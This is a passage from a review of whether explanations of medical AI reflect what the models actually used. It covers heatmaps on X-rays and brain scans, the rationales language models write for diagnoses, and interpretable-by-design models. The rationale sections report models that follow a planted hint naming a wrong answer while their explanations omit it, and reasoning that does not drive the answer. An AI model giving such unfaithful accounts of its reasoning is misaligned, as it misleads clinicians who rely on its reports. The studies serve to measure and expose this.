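| The lesion | The map may be faithful | The map is unfaithful |
| A shortcut elsewhere | The map is unfaithful | The map may be faithful |

A radiologist can see whether a heatmap highlights the disease, but not whether it shows what the model used. A test that measures overlap with the diseased area therefore gives a low score to a map that faithfully shows a shortcut, such as a map highlighting the road when a model uses it to recognize a car, an example from Petsiuk and colleagues.

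*Cross-modal triage network* (2026) describes a system that sorts chest X-rays by urgency and shows an attention map. Experts graded 116 of the maps and found 54.3% acceptable. Another 26.7% missed the disease altogether, mostly because the bright area fell on pacemaker leads or other devices. The model may have used the devices as a sign of serious illness, in which case the map exposed a fault in the model. Alternatively, the attention may have fallen on the devices without affecting the result, which would be a fault in the map. In a separate check on 100 patients, the system's urgency ratings agreed only slightly with a radiologist's (0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so a fault in the model is a real possibility.

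In the brain tumour study by Akter and colleagues, the ordinary model identified pituitary tumours with about 95% accuracy, but its heatmap peaked inside the tumour in only 7% of those cases, and only 3% of the heatmap's brightness lay inside the tumour. Earlier work had shown that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from the choice of slice and the surrounding anatomy, without the tumour. A heatmap that mostly avoids the tumour could therefore be correctly showing what the model used.

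For pituitary tumours, the deletion test seems to support the map, but the insertion test does not. The deletion area was 0.07, against 0.36 overall, where lower is better. On the insertion test, pituitary tumours had the worst result, 0.43 against 0.73 overall. Both results would make sense if any disturbance of the image lowered the pituitary score, regardless of which areas the map highlighted.

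Akter and colleagues trained their second model to produce consistent heatmaps. Across all tumour types, 18% of the brightness in its heatmaps fell inside the tumour, compared with 11% for the ordinary model, but the faithfulness tests gave conflicting results on whether the heatmaps had improved. Akter and colleagues point out that a perfectly consistent heatmap can still highlight a shortcut every time. They also did not measure consistency, so the study does not establish that the training made the heatmaps more consistent.

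### The early chest X-ray studies

Arun and colleagues (2021) tested eight heatmap methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, one for collapsed lung and one for pneumonia. They measured how well each map overlapped the marked region of disease using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every pixel inside the region ranks above every pixel outside it. The maps scored between 0.024 and 0.224 for collapsed lung, compared with 0.404 for a network trained to outline it. For pneumonia, they scored between 0.160 and 0.519, compared with 0.596 for a network trained to draw boxes around it.

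A network trained on radiologists' outlines should be better at drawing them, so these comparisons provide little evidence about faithfulness. Arun and colleagues also ran a test that is relevant to faithfulness, in which they randomised the classifiers' weights. Five of the eight methods failed this test on the collapsed-lung films, and two failed on the pneumonia films.

Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on ten findings and measured only overlap. All seven did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM did best, though its shortfall was largest on small or irregularly shaped findings. They released their outlines as the CheXlocalize dataset. On average across nine of its findings, a chest X-ray network located the disease correctly 59.9% of the time and radiologists 80.1%. *XBench* (2025) cites their work as evidence of a large gap between heatmaps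 and experts. That gap includes both errors in the heatmaps and any cases where the network relied on something other than the lesion.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) found a similar gap. The Grad-CAM peak fell inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of 520 findings with a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The result depended heavily on the disease. The DenseNet's rate was 96.4% for enlarged hearts in the NIH collection, but only 5.3% for pleural thickening in VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection. The heart is large and lies in roughly the same place on every film, so a map's peak could fall inside the outline even if the map contained no information about the patient.

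### Could an average chest do as well?

Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad tested four vision-language models for this: MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5. Their audit was accepted at the medical imaging conference MICCAI 2026. According to *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), an article in the Russian technology press, the researchers used three public datasets and an additional set of patients with collapsed lungs. They compared the models' maps with templates showing where each disease usually appears.

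On typical cases, the maps did no better than the templates. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma located the disease on the individual film only when it was in an unusual place. A high average overlap can therefore come from knowledge of anatomy, which does not help with the individual patient.

MAIRA-2's maps had the greatest overlap, but The New Indian Express reports that the two radiologists who reviewed the maps rated MedGemma's higher. These ratings measure plausibility. The researchers suggest that radiologists may prefer a broader map because they also examine the area around a lesion.

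The audit also found that the models located disease less well when the researchers removed the diagnostic information, a result that bears more closely on faithfulness. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, told the newspaper that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. If so, the heatmap illustrates the diagnosis and may show little of the evidence behind it.

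### Attention compared with occlusion

Sadanandan and Behzadan tested whether attention maps show what the models used. They drew on 637 films from the Spanish PadChest collection with boxes drawn by radiologists, 643 CheXlocalize samples with detailed outlines, and 300 questions from VinDr-CXR. The models included Google's MedGemma-4B, two versions of it with extra training, the radiology model LLaVA-RAD and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B.

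For each PadChest film, they ranked the patches twice, once by attention and once by how much covering each patch weakened the model's answer. They calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Model | Correlation | Attention inside the box | Occlusion effect inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
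| MedGemma-4B | −0.098 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers retrained | −0.050 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers retrained | −0.168 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

The four negative correlations are statistically distinguishable from zero but small, and the correlation for MedGemma-4B on VinDr-CXR was positive (+0.061). These results suggest more strongly that attention is almost unrelated to which patches mattered than that it tends to be lower on the patches that mattered.

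The overlap between an attention map and the radiologist's box can also mislead in either direction. For MedGemma, more of the occlusion effect than of the attention lay inside the box, so a doctor looking at the attention map would underestimate how much the model used the marked area. For Qwen3-VL, the doctor would overestimate it.

Other heatmap methods did no better. When Sadanandan and Behzadan ranked patches by the size of the effect, regardless of direction, the correlation for MedGemma-4B was −0.276 with integrated gradients and −0.263 with attention. On CheXlocalize, no method placed more than 22% of a vision-language model's map inside the radiologist's outline. Sadanandan and Behzadan also scored how well the brightest tenth of MedGemma's attention covered the PadChest boxes. The score was 0.037 for the true boxes and 0.042 for the same boxes moved to the side.

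LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation in the table between attention and occlusion maps, but its occlusion map contains almost no signal. The model barely uses the image and gave the same answer without it 99.1% of the time. A faithful explanation of most of its answers would have to point to the question, which a heatmap on the image cannot do.

Other models can also answer well without the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports a test of 80 cases in which a text-only version of MedGemma got 83.8% right, while the smaller MedGemma-1.5-4B, which can process images, got 66.3%. An accurate answer is therefore weak evidence that the model used the image.

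Some models use the area a radiologist marked, at least on some X-rays. Sadanandan and Behzadan could not extract attention from CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, so they compared covering the radiologist's box with covering a random area of the same size. On the VinDr-CXR collection, covering the box weakened the answer much more than covering a random area did (a difference of 0.568). On PadChest, the difference was 0.038, too small to distinguish from zero. A hospital therefore could not assume that a result from one collection would hold for its own patients.

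Occlusion is the reference in this comparison, despite its weaknesses. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fills and never found a positive correlation, which makes it less likely that the grey squares caused the result.

### Do ordinary classifiers pass?

Sadanandan and Behzadan report that two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, a DenseNet121 and a ResNet50, pass the same tests with Grad-CAM. They take this as evidence that the tests work and that the vision-language models' heatmaps are at fault. However, the difference between the classifiers and the vision-language models is much smaller in their figures than this conclusion suggests.

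One classifier had 20.9% of its heatmap inside the radiologist's outline, slightly less than the best vision-language result of 21.4%. The heatmap's brightest point fell inside the outline 37.5% of the time, compared with up to 51% for a vision-language model. It is hard to count the classifier's 20.9% as a success if MedGemma's 22% counts as a failure.

A pass here means that the classifiers' maps fit the outlines better than shuffled maps, with a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the difference is due to chance alone. With 643 samples, even a small advantage can meet that threshold. Maps from the version of MedGemma with all layers retrained also fit better than shuffled maps on at least one measure for eight of the ten diseases.

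The insertion test gave an equally narrow margin, with an area of 0.690 for DenseNet's heatmap and 0.666 for a random order. The difference is statistically reliable, but the largest difference among the vision-language models was the same size. Sadanandan and Behzadan also do not report a correlation with occlusion for either classifier, although that test is their main evidence against attention maps. The audit gives good reason to distrust the attention maps it examined, but it does not establish that Grad-CAM on an ordinary classifier is faithful.

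*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) later ran the occlusion comparison on ordinary classifiers, using 984 boxes and three network designs. It compared heatmaps from Grad-CAM, its forerunner class activation mapping, and a method called PACE. PACE agreed least with occlusion on all three networks, with a correlation 0.047 to 0.069 below that of class activation mapping. The deletion test did not rank the methods consistently, and on one network it placed PACE above Grad-CAM. Even for ordinary classifiers, then, the measured faithfulness of a heatmap depends on the mapping method, the network and the test.

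### Keeping only the cases where the marked region mattered

An overlap score would say more about faithfulness if testers knew that the model had used the marked region. Xiong and colleagues built a benchmark, MedGround-Bench, on this idea. They took 6,170 questions of the form "Is there evidence of [attribute] in the image?" from three chest X-ray collections and put them to six vision-language models. A case entered the benchmark for a particular model only if it passed three checks:

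1. The model answered correctly.
2. The answer changed when an image-editing model, RadEdit, replaced the marked finding with normal-looking tissue.
3. The answer stayed the same when RadEdit edited the rest of the film instead.

Between 1.4% and 20.3% of the questions survived, depending on the model and collection. On ImaGenome, Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the questions correctly and 3% survived, while MedGemma-4B answered 58% correctly and 20% survived. MedGemma-4B, though less accurate, seems to have relied on the marked region far more often. Every question concerned a finding that was present, so a model that tended to answer "yes" could score well without using the film.

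Not all of the excluded cases involve shortcuts. RadEdit may have left traces of the disease, or the model may have used evidence both inside and outside the box. Xiong and colleagues note that the checks may also exclude findings that depend on the whole image, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest.

The surviving cases, 1,880 with direct answers and 2,060 with step-by-step reasoning, allowed them to compare 11 existing methods and a new one of their own, MedFocus. These are the average IoU scores for some of the methods on direct answers, in percent:

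| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from the best single head | 15.9 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that none of the existing methods reliably finds the evidence the models used. The low scores support this, but the ranking of the methods needs careful interpretation. On ImaGenome, gradient-weighted attention ranked above Grad-CAM, but it covered 99.9% of the marked area by highlighting a region about two and a half times as large. Occlusion ranked lower because it covered only 37% of the marked area, although 60% of what it highlighted was inside that area, compared with 45% for Grad-CAM.

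Occlusion's low coverage may be partly due to the model using only some of the box. The checks show that the model needed something in the box, but not that it used the whole box. If a model recognised pneumonia from one edge of the opacity, a map of that edge would be faithful but would get a low IoU. The score also depends on the cut-off between highlighted and ignored pixels. When Xiong and colleagues tuned the cut-off for each method, the average score for integrated gradients doubled from 13.2 to 26.4, although the attributions were calculated the same way.

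MedFocus covers whole anatomical regions, such as the left lung or the heart, and reports the one that most reduces the probability of the model's answer when covered. It chooses from 11 regions defined in ImaGenome, and its lead over the next best method was largest on that collection (15 points) and only 1 point on VinDr-CXR. A separate check on a subset of the cases gives better evidence of its faithfulness. The average probability of the original answer was 0.22 with the chosen region covered, compared with 0.57 when an area of the same size was covered elsewhere.

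MedGround-Bench cannot test explanations of wrong answers because its first check removes them. Xiong and colleagues excluded wrong answers because nobody can mark the evidence for a mistake in advance. When models answered directly, this check excluded between 15% and 83% of the questions, depending on the model and collection.

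## Do the reasons a language model writes match what produced its diagnosis?

A large language model such as ChatGPT can give reasons for a diagnosis in fluent medical prose. It produces these reasons the same way it produces the diagnosis, so they are not a record of the calculation behind it. They may still describe that calculation accurately, but only testing them against the model can show whether they do.

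### How a model writes its reasons

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, then picks one. In a multiple-choice test, the diagnosis can be a single token, such as "B", and the explanation may be a hundred more, each from its own calculation. Because the model learned from text written by people, the most likely words after "the diagnosis is pneumonia because" are the ones a textbook would use, and they will sound right whatever produced the diagnosis.

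An explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot have affected that answer. Many models write their reasoning first, which is called chain of thought. This reasoning may affect the answer, because the model calculates its answer from the text that comes before it. But that text also includes the description of the patient, and the model might have given the same answer from the description alone.

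A doctor could take a model's rationale to mean that the findings it names influenced the answer, or that the model reached the answer through the steps it wrote. These claims need different tests. Most tests of medical rationales use exam questions, often from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A typical question describes a patient and offers a few possible answers.

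### Cues that the rationale leaves out

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's explanations can leave out what biased its answer. In an example based on that work, Matton, Ness and colleagues (*Walk the Talk?*, 2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. Over 100 runs it chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, character and skills. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, who was now the woman, 70% of the time, and none of its explanations before or after the swap mentioned gender.

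Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tried a blunter cue on three commercial models. They took 100 MedQA questions and added a line stating that a particular option was correct. When the line named a wrong option, the models usually followed it:

| Model | Followed the wrong hint | Fall in accuracy | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost none |
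| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost none |

This kind of test can show that a model's rationale for an individual patient's diagnosis is incomplete. If the model answers A without the hint and B with it, but its rationale argues for B from the patient's symptoms alone, the rationale omits what changed the answer. The change is unlikely to be due to chance, because the hint changed between 72% and 82% of answers, while deleting a passage from the question changed only about 10%.

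A program counted the mentions by searching for certain phrases, so it may have missed subtle mentions. The hint was also cruder than anything in a medical record. A referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis might have a similar effect, and a doctor could check by deleting the referrer's opinion and asking the model again.

Some cues had no effect. Afolabi and colleagues also showed the models three solved examples in which the correct answer was always B, but the models then wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. The models' explanations never mentioned the position of the answer, but there was little reason to mention a cue that had not affected the diagnosis.

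### Removing a cited finding

Hints show whether a rationale omits something. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tests whether the findings a rationale does name affected the answer. The researchers asked six models 150 MedQA questions, and each model gave an answer and listed the clinical concepts it cited as reasons. They then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The score for a question is the share of cited concepts whose removal changed the answer.

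In their worked example, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had been exposed to lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The question asks what further evaluation would most likely find. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone, a feature of the genetic condition DiGeorge syndrome, and cited five concepts:

| Cited concept | Answer after removal | Verdict |
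|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features | Unchanged | Unused |
| Cardiac anomalies | Changed | Causal |
| Maternal substance use | Unchanged | Unused |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Causal |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Changed | Causal |

The score is the share of cited concepts that change the answer when removed, so 3 out of 5 gives 0.60. Across all models and questions, only 23.3% of cited concepts changed the answer. The score averaged 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues infer that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then add a respectable-sounding rationale.

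The figures do not establish this, because removing one finding at a time can miss a finding the model relied on if the remaining findings support the same diagnosis. A model that relied on a fever, a cough, crackles in the chest and a shadow on the X-ray would probably still diagnose pneumonia without any one of them. If it listed all four, its rationale would be faithful but its score would be zero. Clear cases tend to have several findings that support the same diagnosis, and models tend to get clear cases right, so correct answers should score lower even if every rationale is faithful. The results by difficulty fit this account. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, scored 0.035 on the easiest questions and 0.382 on the hardest.

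Removing a cited symptom changed the answer 19.2% of the time, compared with 31.8% for anatomical findings, and Bolla and colleagues advise doctors to be wary of rationales based on symptoms. The same objection applies to this advice, since symptoms may simply overlap more with the rest of the case.

In the newborn's case, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism are conclusions the model drew, and neither appears in the description of the baby. If there was nothing to delete, the model received the same question again, and its new answer shows only that its first answer was uncertain. Low parathyroid hormone does appear among the answer options, but deleting the chosen option would force a different answer whatever the model had relied on.

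Answers can also change by chance, because these models usually pick their words partly at random. One of three rewordings of the newborn's question changed the answer too, although the clinical content was the same. The size of this effect is possible to estimate, since Bolla and colleagues also put each unaltered question to each model ten times. Suppose a model gives its usual answer on 90% of runs and one other answer on the rest. Two runs will then disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Applying the same sum to the six models gives these figures:

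| Model | Runs with the usual answer | Disagreement expected by chance, at most | Removals that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 96% | 8% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92% | 15% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 92% | 15% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91% | 16% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 83% | 28% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 73% | 39% | 28% |

The third column is a rough upper limit on chance disagreement. The true figure is lower if a few questions cause most of the instability, and the calculation assumes that the removal queries used the same random setting as the repeated runs. Even so, chance could account for the whole score of the last three models, though not of the first three. Chance would also raise the scores of incorrect answers if models' answers vary more on questions they get wrong. Bolla and colleagues found higher scores where answers were less consistent (a correlation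 of −0.466).

A better experiment would include a control for each of these possibilities:

| Possible reason for the result | Control |
|---|---|
| Other findings support the same answer | Remove the cited findings in pairs, and then all together |
| The cited concept is not in the case | Test only findings that the model can quote from the case |
| The answer varies by chance | Ask the unaltered question as many times as the altered one |
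| Any deletion upsets the model | Delete uncited passages of similar length |

If removing all the cited findings together doesn't change the diagnosis, the rationale probably cited the wrong ones. The model might also have recognised the question from its training data, in which case the patient's findings had little effect on the diagnosis.

Afolabi and colleagues used one of these controls. They required models to support each step of reasoning with an exact quotation from the question, then blanked out one quotation at a time. About 10% of these deletions changed the answer. Across all questions, accuracy fell slightly for all three models. The researchers nevertheless report that deletions helped more often than they harmed, which they interpret as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. They compared the share of wrong answers that deletions corrected with the share of correct answers that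 deletions made wrong. These shares have very different bases. ChatGPT-5 answered 92 questions correctly and 8 incorrectly, so its rate of corrected answers depends on only 8 questions.

For a single patient, the removal test is more informative when the answer changes. If deleting the baby's heart defect changes the answer on repeated runs, the defect mattered to that answer, but it may still have contributed alongside the other findings even if the answer stays the same.

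Bolla and colleagues also warn against treating agreement among models as a reason to trust a diagnosis. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of cited concepts overlapped by only 9%. The warning may be sound, but the low overlap is weak evidence for it. A single model's lists overlapped by only 3% to 14% when it answered the same question twice, so much of the mismatch between models could come from wording.

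### Measuring how far each finding moves the answer

Matton and colleagues designed a test that deals with chance more carefully. It has five steps:

1. Another model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in the question, such as the patient's vital signs.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question once for each concept, leaving that concept out.
3. The model under test answers the original and each rewritten version 50 times.
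4. The researchers measure how far each omission shifts the spread of answers.
5. They compare these shifts with how often the explanations cite each concept.

The shift is a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

effect = Σ P′(a) × log [ P′(a) / P(a) ]

*P(a)* is the probability of answer *a* to the original question, *P′(a)* is its probability without the concept, and the sum is over the possible answers. An effect of zero means omitting the concept did not change the probabilities. If there are two possible answers and omitting the concept lowers the probability of one from 90% to 60%, the effect is about 0.31 (using natural logarithms).

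The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations cite them. It is close to 1 when the explanations mostly cite the concepts that matter most. Unlike the removal test, it also covers concepts that the explanations leave out. On 30 MedQA questions about patients, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. These scores are very uncertain (the 90% interval for GPT-4o is 0.05 to 0.65), so the ranking of the three models, all now old, is unreliable.

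One of the questions describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. She has low blood pressure and a slow pulse, is alert and oriented on arrival, insists that she is fat, and refuses further fluids and food. The question asks for the best long-term treatment. These are three of the concepts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Explanations that cited it |
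|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

The patient's mental status affected Claude's answer more than any other concept in the question, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. A doctor who read them would think Claude had based its decision mainly on her vital signs and her refusal of treatment.

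This is more direct evidence about one patient than an average over many questions would be, but it is uncertain. The faithfulness score for the question is −0.27, with an interval from −0.75 to 0.22. Fifty runs of each version are enough to detect a fall from 90% to 60% in how often the model gives its usual answer, but they would usually miss a fall to 80%. To get more precise estimates from the same number of runs, Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that assumes similar concepts have effects of similar size in different questions. The estimate for this woman therefore depends partly on data from other patients and could be misleading if her case is unusual.

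The method also removes only one concept at a time. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several at once.

### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

A model's rationale can name the right findings even if writing it did not affect the answer. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested whether written reasoning affected the answers of 14 models on four sets of medical questions. They had each model write a chain of thought, damaged it and had the model continue from there. The damage included cutting the chain in half, deleting a step and replacing a decisive word. Accuracy stayed within 1.6 percentage points of the original for 11 of the 14 models. The researchers also had nine of the models answer without any written reasoning, which typically changed accuracy by only 0.4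 points.

Two of the models were specially trained to write long chains of reasoning. They wrote much more, but in 93% of cases they gave the same answer after at least one cut to the chain. Both are small, and large reasoning models may behave differently on harder problems.

These results suggest that the models did not need their written reasoning to answer exam questions. The question was still in the input, so they could derive the answer from it again. Individual answers may also have changed even though accuracy was stable, because an answer that becomes right for one patient can offset one that becomes wrong for another.

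Xu and colleagues also altered the questions. In one example they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness". Llama-3.1-8B carried on writing about the acute form and chose the same drug. Across 11 models whose reasoning they could read, they recorded whether the chain mentioned the altered detail and whether the answer changed. Their published figures imply this breakdown:

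| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentions the altered detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain does not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The 72.9%, which Xu and colleagues treat as their main measure of failure, does not distinguish rationales that misstate the question from those that only leave out a detail. The chain about mountain sickness is at fault because it described a condition that was no longer in the question. But a rationale that leaves out a detail may be faithful if that detail had no influence on the answer. Two clinicians checked 197 of the altered questions and judged that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so in most cases the answer did not need to change.

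It is more worrying that in 16.6% of cases the altered detail changed the answer but the chain of thought did not mention it. These cases make up about 85% of all changed answers. The models always picked the most probable token, so random sampling does not explain the changes, although some models may react to any change of wording.

Xu and colleagues call the reasoning chains "decorative", meaning that they do not drive the choice of answer. They point out that this is a weaker criticism than calling the chains unfaithful, which would mean that they misdescribe what did drive the choice.

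*Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite in models that read images. The researchers took the reasoning that LLaVA-Med and MedGemma wrote about radiology images and changed one clinical detail in it, such as the presence of a mass. They kept only cases in which the edited reasoning implied a different answer. When they inserted the edited text as the model's own reasoning, LLaVA-Med gave the implied answer 73.5% of the time and MedGemma 61.6%. When they presented it as outside evidence, the figures were 33.3% and 55.9%. Rewording the reasoning without changing the clinical facts changed under 3% of answers, so chance explains little of the effect.

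The two studies' results may differ because they made different kinds of edit. If the question is whether there is a mass, and the researcher changes "there is a mass in the right lower lobe" to "there is no mass", answering "yes" would contradict the edited sentence. Most of the edits by Xu and colleagues removed or rearranged steps, so the model could still answer from the question. A model may follow its written reasoning when that reasoning states a conclusion, but still be able to answer without it.

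Neither result shows why the model wrote that there was a mass. The model may have detected one, or it may have responded to a shortcut in the image. When Bhowal and colleagues replaced the image with a plain grey one, both models relied even more on the text. They describe an earlier chest X-ray study by Moll and colleagues in which written cues also shifted the explanations more than visual cues did. Swapping left and right affected the answer less than any other kind of edit, which is a concern because the side of the body matters so much in medicine.

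For one patient, an edit of this kind can show that the answer depended on a sentence in the reasoning. That sentence still needs testing against the scan, for example by covering the region it describes. Another approach would be to compare the written reasoning with the model's internal calculations. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), which reviews existing ways of grading such reasoning, found nobody who had made this comparison for clinical reasoning, and it calls faithfulness the clearest gap.

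### Does the rationale help to predict other answers?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer the best evidence in favour of written explanations. They argue that hint tests will become less useful as models learn to resist hints, and that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answer in a similar case. For example, if a model diagnoses heart disease in one patient but not in another who differs only in age, a faithful explanation of the first diagnosis should mention age.

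They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Three of the datasets are medical and cover heart disease, diabetes and the recurrence of breast cancer. The cases in each pair are real records that differ in at most two features. Five models, four of them also among the 18, acted as observers. Each saw the first case and the model's answer, and predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

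gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, which is 9.55 of a possible 27.5 points, or a gain of 34.7%. Gains across all 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%, and the diabetes dataset had the highest average gain (42.8%). This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about how the models behave. Mayne and colleagues also ran two models repeatedly to check how much of the shortfall came from inconsistent answers. Perfect predictions would have given gains of 78% and 91% for these models, well above the roughly 35% that the explanations achieved.

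Much of the gain may come from the plausibility of the explanations. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, and the observers did almost as well. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. In every family, the substitutes produced between 88% and 95% of the gain, although the models that wrote them had no access to the original model's calculations. The models' own explanations had a small but consistent advantage, which Mayne and colleagues take as a sign that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks.

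The explanations also corrected a bias in the observers. Without explanations, the observers predicted too often that the answer would change. The two strongest observers were less prone to this, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. None of the observers were doctors, so the benefit to a doctor is unknown.

The medical cases are also much simpler than real ones. Each is a short description built from a few categories, such as "normal cholesterol", and the answer is yes or no. A long hospital record or a scan contains far more information that could affect a model's answer and be left out of its explanation.

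Mayne and colleagues say their measure describes the average case and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. They counted an explanation as highly misleading if it led all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in 5% to 15% of cases, and in roughly 6% to 9% for the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models they list. In the breast cancer data, misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. A doctor cannot tell from these rates whether the explanation for a particular patient is misleading. An early analysis suggests explanations are more helpful when the model states higher confidence, but this is also a tendency across many cases.

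## Can a diagnostic model be built so that its explanation is its own computation?

A developer can build a model that is interpretable by design instead of testing post hoc explanations such as SHAP values and heatmaps. Several such designs exist for patient records and scans, and each makes part of the computation visible but leaves another part hidden.

### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

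The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made an influential case for models whose explanations are their own computations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She describes a post hoc explanation as a second model that imitates the first. If this readable second model matched the first for every input, nobody would need the first. An explanation that is simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model for 90% of patients is wrong for the other 10%, and a doctor cannot tell which group her patient is in.

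An imitation can also match the model's outputs while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score of a defendant's risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a score based only on those two could have produced the same pattern. Rudin concludes that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, and suggests banning black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

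The argument applies to post hoc explanations meant to imitate the whole model, but it does not rule out narrower ones. For example, "Covering the marker lowers this patient's score from 0.90 to 0.70" can be exactly true without being a copy of the model. But somebody has to think of covering the marker, whereas an interpretable model would show the marker's influence without a separate test.

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful features. In one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, a criminal risk score that uses more than 130 factors. She expects such results more generally because many different models usually fit a limited amount of data almost equally well, and a large set of good models probably includes an interpretable one. This argument is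 a reason to look for an interpretable model, but it doesn't prove that one exists. Rudin acknowledges that the search can take a lot of computation and expertise.

Scans are a harder case, because a short rule about individual pixels would mean nothing to a doctor. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images and that interpretability is harder to define for them. She proposes a network that compares parts of an image with stored examples, though she says these networks are harder to train than ordinary ones.

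### Additive models and the asthma case

Additive models are the simplest of these designs for patient records. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used a version that also lets selected pairs of features act together:

log-odds = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

They applied it to 14,199 pneumonia patients, each described by 46 features, to predict who would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. The model had 56 terms, and a doctor could view each one as a graph.

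The graph for asthma showed that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that had lowered their risk.

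Researchers had found the same asthma pattern in the mid-1990s, in a set of rules learned from pneumonia records. Their neural networks were more accurate than the rules and had presumably learned the pattern too. The researchers knew how to correct the networks for asthma, but not what else might need correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also look low-risk because they received extra care. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression. With the additive model, Caruana and colleagues could delete the asthma term or redraw its graph. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients received extra care too.

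Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those patients received the same care. Caruana (2022) pointed out in a later talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, that a model scores better on the test set if it learns the asthma pattern. The same model could suit a health insurer but need repair before a doctor used it to choose a treatment.

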